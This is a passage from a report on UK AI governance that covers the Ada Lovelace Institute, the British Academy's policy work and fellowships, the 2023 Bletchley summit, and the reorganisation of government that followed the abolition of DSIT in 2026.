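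The Institute argues that governments have been slow to regulate AI and may give up existing protections for uncertain economic gains. Its guiding principle is that, at each stage from developing an AI system to using it, whoever can best manage a risk should have the incentive and the power to do so. It therefore plans to study whether investors, buyers and the companies that check AI systems have commercial reasons to want better governance. This may be a realistic choice in Britain, where ministers have been reluctant to legislate. Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, reported growing pressure for a law on the most advanced AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that copyright law and a lack of infrastructure already effectively banned superintelligence, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

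In its strategy, the Institute claims to have influenced the governance of biometrics, the design and adoption of contact tracing and vaccine passports, and the EU's AI Act, but it does not explain how much difference it made in each case.

### Hetan Shah's roles

The closest personal link between the Academy and the Institute is Hetan Shah. He was executive director of the Royal Statistical Society when he joined the advisory group, and still held that post when the Foundation appointed him to the first permanent board in late 2018. The Nuffield Foundation's *First board members appointed to lead Ada Lovelace Institute* says the appointments followed open recruitment. The other three members were the technology adviser Alix Dunn, the political scientist Helen Margetts and the philosopher Huw Price.

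Shah had no post at the Academy until February 2020, when he became its chief executive after eight years at the Royal Statistical Society. Social Science Space's *RSS's Hetan Shah Tapped to Head British Academy* (2019) reported the appointment that November. Wilson also retired from the Institute in February 2020, and Shah, by then deputy chair, became interim chair. For up to four months he ran the Academy and chaired the Institute's board, until the computer scientist Wendy Hall took over as chair on 1 June 2020. An undated biography, Bennett School's *Hetan Shah*, lists him as both the Academy's chief executive and the Institute's vice chair, so he probably returned to his earlier role.

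He appears to have left the Institute since. In July 2026 LSE's *Hetan Shah, Chief Executive of the British Academy, joins DSI* (2026) described him as the Academy's current chief executive but referred to his role at the Institute in the past tense. His biography on the British Academy's *Senior Management Team* page lists several outside posts but not the Institute. It is unclear when he left. The 2018 terms allowed board members three years with a possible two-year extension, which would have taken him to late 2023.

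Shah's two jobs must have made it easy for the organisations to exchange information, but they gave the Academy no authority over the Institute. The Foundation had chosen him while he was running a different partner organisation, and he kept his board seat when he moved. Price is one of the Academy's more than 1,800 Fellows, and having one Fellow on a board of this kind is no sign of institutional influence.

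The Royal Society had a similar link at a higher level. Nuffield Foundation's *Dame Julie Maxton appointed as Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* records that the Foundation made Maxton chair of the Institute's board while she was still the Royal Society's executive director. She succeeded Hall for a three-year term that apparently began in October 2023 and would have ended in October 2026. It is unclear whether the Foundation renewed it.

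### The Institute's position in 2026

The original commitment to the Institute averaged £1 million a year, but in 2025 the Nuffield Foundation spent £2.9 million on it, a little over 9% of the Foundation's £30.8 million total charitable spending. Marcus has been director since June 2024. She previously led work on the National Data Strategy at DCMS, according to Smart Data Research UK's *Gaia Marcus*. In October 2025 the Institute sought up to four new board members with experience in areas such as government, technology and academic research (Ada Lovelace Institute's *Oversight Board Members* (2025)).

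The Institute's standing is harder to measure. The Nuffield Foundation's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) calls the Foundation's three research centres "highly respected institutions", but the Foundation created and funds them. Access to international meetings is somewhat better evidence. Francine Bennett, then interim director, took part in the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to the British Library's *Francine Bennett*. The Institute also attended the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, where it called for international cooperation on AI governance.

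The Institute outlasted the CDEI because their parent organisations wanted different things. Neither body had a statutory footing or was a separate legal entity, so its parent could close it. Ministers came to want a unit that would carry out their own policy, whereas the Nuffield Foundation answers to trustees and has a charitable purpose that does not change with an election. The Foundation reviewed its strategy in 2025 and kept AI among its priorities. The Institute is independent of ministers but depends on one charity for most of its money.

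It also has less claim on the government's attention than the CDEI had at first, because no minister has promised to answer its recommendations.

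## The Academy's work with government on AI, 2022 to 2026

In 2017 the Academy had asked the government for a new institution. From 2022 it mostly gave evidence in response to officials' questions, brought officials together with scholars in private, and paid researchers to work inside ministries and regulators. This gave the Academy's experts regular contact with AI policymakers, who often chose the questions the experts worked on.

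### Advice on inequality and regulation, 2022

In early 2022 the Government Office for Science, which brings scientific evidence to ministers and officials, asked the Academy to study how government could support access to important technologies, and investment in them, without entrenching inequality. The working group included Carrie Heitmeyer of the Government Office for Science and three Fellows of the Academy, among them Helen Margetts. Heitmeyer's membership probably made the findings more useful to officials, but it also gave the office that requested the study a say in the work. The British Academy's description of the study as an "independent project" on its *Digital Society* page therefore needs some qualification.

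The year-long project examined digital technology in general, not only AI. Technology can narrow or widen inequalities, and people who are already disadvantaged often find it harder to access or learn to use. The British Academy's *Technology and Inequality Roundtable Series Summary of Discussions* covers three meetings held that November. It notes that people increasingly need digital skills to find work, use services and obtain redress, and cites an estimate that more than 10 million people in the UK lacked basic digital skills. The Academy published a long report on digital poverty in 2022 and a policy brief in 2023, and the findings informed a review of policy options. The commission guaranteed this work an audience in government, but did not guarantee that ministers would act on it.

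The Academy also advised on AI regulation in 2022, hosting an online meeting on 23 February between scholars and the Office for AI, the government team then drafting a white paper on the subject. According to the British Academy (2022), experts from the other national academies and professional bodies also took part.

### The AI Safety Summit of 2023

The government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It concentrated on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, and only about 150 people attended. DSIT therefore organised events beforehand to hear from others. One was a private roundtable with the Academy on 12 October, where officials met experts from the humanities and social sciences to discuss AI and the public good.

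The main message, in a summary by the British Academy (2023), was that policymakers should deal with near-term and medium-term risks alongside long-term ones. If the government concentrated on speculative dangers, people might conclude that nobody was attending to the disinformation, online abuse, fraud and biased systems they already faced. The summary also called for:

- different rules for different uses of AI, much as Leyser had argued in 2017;
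- regulators with the expertise, powers and data to respond quickly;
- attention to the market power of the few companies able to train large language models;
- a clear policy on how to protect the creative industries, including their copyright;
- regular public engagement, to avoid a backlash like the one against genetically modified organisms.

Several of these points appear in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of the preliminary events published the day before the summit. It covers present harms, monopoly power, the importance of hearing public views and the role of social scientists in understanding bias. But the government did not link any point to a particular event, and warned that the contents were neither its policy nor a consensus. The Academy describes its roundtable as one of four official events, but the government counted 24 events and named six partners,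 including the Royal Society and techUK, so the same points could have come from several sources.

The summit's official outputs contain the roundtable's main message but few of its details. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) names the Academy among the hosts of earlier discussions. It has a section on tackling current risks alongside frontier risks and records a call to bring the same urgency and "cross-disciplinary expertise" to both. The government said that its new AI Safety Institute would examine social harms such as bias and misinformation.

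The firm agreements, however, were about frontier AI. Countries signed a declaration on its risks and supported an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some also agreed with the leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. None of these agreements dealt with copyright, market power or regulators' access to data.

Others also made the Academy's main request. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had already said on 26 October that work on the frontier should go together with action on immediate harms. On the summit's first day, campaigners and experts attending it went further, urging governments in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) to prioritise regulation of established harms instead of focusing narrowly on frontier models. The Academy may have helped to keep present harms on the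 agenda, but they would probably have been there without it.

After the summit, the Academy, the Royal Society, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Academy of Medical Sciences issued *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*. They welcomed the progress made and asked for action on immediate as well as long-term risks, safety standards that take account of ethics and society, and public involvement from the outset. They also offered experts to help future summits and safety institutes look ahead. This was an offer to assist bodies that governments had designed, whereas six years earlier two of the four academies had proposed an institution of their own design.

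The Academy also held public debates through the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the official summits. The Academy says it hosted one on AI and good work with University College London (UCL) on 30 October 2023, chaired by Jack Stilgoe, UCL's professor of science and technology policy. In February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris, it held another on what the humanities and social sciences could contribute to AI in the public interest.

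### The Digital Society programme

In late 2023 the Academy began a programme of its own on what makes a good digital society. It divided the work into four stages:

1. possibilities: what a good digital society could be;
2. principles: which values should underpin it;
3. processes: which mechanisms could put those values into effect;
4. practices: what this looks like in real organisations.

Mankoo and Digby (2024), both members of the Academy's staff, argued in *What are the Possibilities of a Good Digital Society?* that it made sense for the programme to start with people's different hopes and fears about technology. They considered principles valuable but easy to misunderstand or misapply, so the programme goes on to mechanisms and practice.

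The Academy published discussion papers for the opening stage in 2024, thirteen according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Associate Professor Ekaterina Hertog featured as part of British Academy's Digital Society*. Some contributors questioned the premise. The Digital Good Network, a group of researchers and practitioners, asked who gets to decide whether a technology is good, and for whom. Peter Bloom argued that the UK's "pro-innovation" approach and the EU's focus on individual protections were both too narrow, and proposed collective ownership and participatory government of technology instead.

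Others dealt with particular services. Anna Dent examined Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, which relies heavily on automated decisions. She argued that standardised digital processes can discriminate against claimants, and that the most vulnerable usually suffer most. She contrasted this with local schemes in Scotland and Liverpool that design support with the people who use it. These have improved employment outcomes, but she doubted that a national system tying benefits to job-seeking could easily copy them. Helen Jay took public service broadcasting as a model, because British media policy has tried to promote desirable things, such as trusted information, as well as prevent harm.

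These papers offered officials many ideas but no agreed programme. The Academy then held a workshop on the principles behind them, according to its *Introduction to discussion paper series* (2024), and asked for further evidence by 31 March 2025. Its *Call for evidence* defined "principles" as statements that could provide a moral foundation for policy but were not themselves recommendations. The Academy planned to map the principles already in use across government, industry, research and civil society, and to show what its disciplines could add.

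The British Academy has since reported, in its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2025-2026* (2026), that it identified a set of principles for "good" digital policymaking, including the governance of AI. The annual report does not list the principles, and the Academy does not appear to have published them elsewhere. Outsiders therefore cannot yet compare them with the four in the 2017 report or check whether any department has used them.

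In the same year, the Academy gave a "Digital and AI explainer" to selected policymakers, formed an advisory group on AI in universities and research, and developed a series of "policy labs" where senior officials, companies and academics could work on particular problems. Most of this happens out of public view, so its effect is hard to judge.

### The fellowships of 2025

The Academy's closest contact with AI policymakers came through its Innovation Fellowships, which place researchers with outside organisations. In 2025 it announced seven 12-month fellowships on AI and digital policy. It funded them with DSIT and Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), a research programme that brings the arts and humanities into work on responsible AI. The University of Edinburgh leads BRAID in partnership with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the BBC, and the Arts and Humanities Research Council funds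 it, according to UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)*.

The awards listed in the British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships* add up to £639,991.

| Fellow | University | Host | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie Frost | University for the Creative Arts | Culture department | Digital innovation and regional growth | £64,102 |
| Richard Osborne | Glasgow | Culture department | AI, intellectual property and the creative industries | £88,821 |
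| Natalie Leesakul | Nottingham | DSIT, AI Policy Directorate | How regulation affects the adoption of AI | £106,704 |
| Jack Stilgoe | UCL | DSIT, AI Security Institute | The government's approach to AI safety | £93,866 |
| Stergios Aidinlis | Durham | Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | AI regulation and auditing | £72,495 |
| Yiquan Gu | Reading | Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | AI regulation and auditing | £119,718 |
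| Pieter Verdegem | Westminster | Ofcom | AI and public trust in information | £94,286 |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI systems for the government. It was announced around the time of the Bletchley summit as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. Ofcom, the ICO and the competition and financial regulators set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in 2020. This partly met the complaint about poor coordination made at the academies' 2017 seminar, but the forum is voluntary and cannot give its members instructions.

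#### How the hosts shaped the research

The hosts and the Academy together set the scope of each fellowship to match the hosts' priorities. Under the rules in the British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships Scheme 2024-25, Route B*, applicants chose one of the advertised subjects and explained why they suited it. They did not have to submit a research proposal, and could not contact the host about their application. Successful candidates then agreed a work plan with the host. Those who worked most closely with a team also had to keep time free for whatever officials needed.

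Some of the subjects suited the Academy's own interests. AISI suggested asking what had made earlier technologies safe and successful, how to establish that AI caused a particular harm, and how the public regards trade-offs between safety and usefulness. Historians, lawyers and social scientists can help with these questions, and participants in the 2023 roundtable had recommended learning from history.

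The benefit for researchers was access, as fellows could expect to write policy notes, brief senior officials and sometimes ministers, and meet people across government. The Academy argued that policy often depends on having good evidence at the right moment, which is difficult for outsiders to provide.

In return, fellows gave up some independence. Those at DSIT had to follow the Civil Service code, and those at Ofcom had to accept a confidentiality clause. AISI required higher security clearance for its most sensitive work. Most importantly, every output needed the host's agreement, and fellows had to discuss academic papers with the host before writing them up. A department could therefore keep an unwelcome finding private. The academies had wanted the CDEI to work much more openly.

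These restrictions are normal for people who see confidential government work, and fellows remained employees of their universities. The arrangement suits research that helps a department carry out its policy better, but is much less suitable for deciding whether the policy is right. The scheme does not replace the outside scrutiny that the academies originally proposed.

#### What the placements produced

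It is unclear what Stilgoe's placement at AISI produced. If it led to no publications, the public could not tell whether an expert on the politics of technology had influenced AISI's thinking on safety. The placement could still have succeeded, because a fellow's most useful work may be a conversation or an internal briefing.

Verdegem's placement at Ofcom had more clearly defined uses. He was to compare how media companies use AI with how people believe they use it, study the skills people need to judge AI-generated information, and examine the effect of that information on trust in news. Ofcom expected the findings to help with its reviews of the BBC and other public service media, its media literacy programme and its online safety duties. Its future reviews may show whether it used them.

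The Academy's evaluation cannot yet show whether the placements changed any policy. In 2025–26 it completed a baseline study of the Innovation Fellowships as a whole, which records the situation at the start so that evaluators can measure later change. The Academy reports that DSIT recognised the study for its methods of capturing impact. That is encouraging, but DSIT was also the scheme's main funder and hosted two of the seven fellows.

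The DRCF is taking part again in the 2026–27 round, a modest sign that hosts found the scheme useful. BRAID is also supporting this round. According to the British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships Scheme 2026-27, Route B Policy-led Scope Summary* (2026), the DRCF now encourages applicants to suggest their own topics, from companies' dependence on AI to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models.

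### Work with Skills England

The other placement in the 2026–27 round, with Skills England, grew out of an existing relationship with the agency, which is responsible for understanding the country's skills needs. In November 2024 Skills England, a government agency, and the Academy held a roundtable on AI skills for officials, Fellows and other specialists. Innovation Fellows already working with the agency on AI skills also took part.

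According to the British Academy (2025), participants at the meeting discussed how earlier technologies had changed the skills people needed, which the academies' 2018 review of AI and work had covered. They also discussed the difficulties that an ageing population, the pace of innovation and unequal access to work create for skills policy, and how to track the spread of AI across the economy so that the government could plan training.

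The new fellow will work with Skills England and the Department for Work and Pensions on a related problem. The government wants to train 10 million workers to use AI, and the fellow will study which places and groups need the training most. The questions include which workers are most exposed to AI and least able to adapt, and what puts people off training. Skills England is open to the fellow helping shape the project, provided it stays on this subject. The Academy's work on this subject has moved from a general review in 2018 to a meeting and then to a researcher working on a specific programme, the clearest example of its newer approach.

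### The abolition of DSIT

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and distributed its work among other departments. DSIT had been the Academy's main funder, its partner before the Bletchley summit and the host of two of its fellows.

Science and innovation moved to an enlarged business ministry. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) gives its name as the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The government first abbreviated this to DBIST and corrected it to BIST on 27 July, so both forms are in use. Some reports also got the full name wrong. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, for example, ends it with "Science and Technology".

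On 3 August the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to three secretaries of state about the machinery of government changes (*Letter from Chair of SITC re Machinery of government*, 2026). Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* reported that, two weeks after the announcement, it was still unclear where many of DSIT's civil servants would go.

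Several parts of government now share responsibility for AI policy. Kanishka Narayan is minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and BIST, and attends cabinet, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. Both departments issued his speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Claire Penketh of BCS, the professional body for computing, explained that a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government directs overall strategy, while the culture department has regained "Digital" in its name and taken on online harms and digital skills.

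AISI's position is less certain. It seems to have moved closer to the Cabinet Office, which announced in September that Jade Leung would be both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Cabinet Office's AI Taskforce (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) lists AISI separately among the bodies issuing the announcement. Yet at the end of November, the page of AISI's website carrying its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still placed it within DSIT. The uncertainty came at an awkward time, because calls for AI regulation were growing and AISI was treading what Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, called "a delicate path".

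The Academy's government grant came from DSIT's science and research budget, so BIST has probably taken it over. In the year to March 2026, DSIT provided £55.7 million, about four-fifths of the Academy's income. Before DSIT was abolished, it confirmed the main grant for 2026–27 in a formal letter, with no increase in cash terms. It also notified the Academy of rises of 4% for 2027–28 and 2% for each of the next two years.
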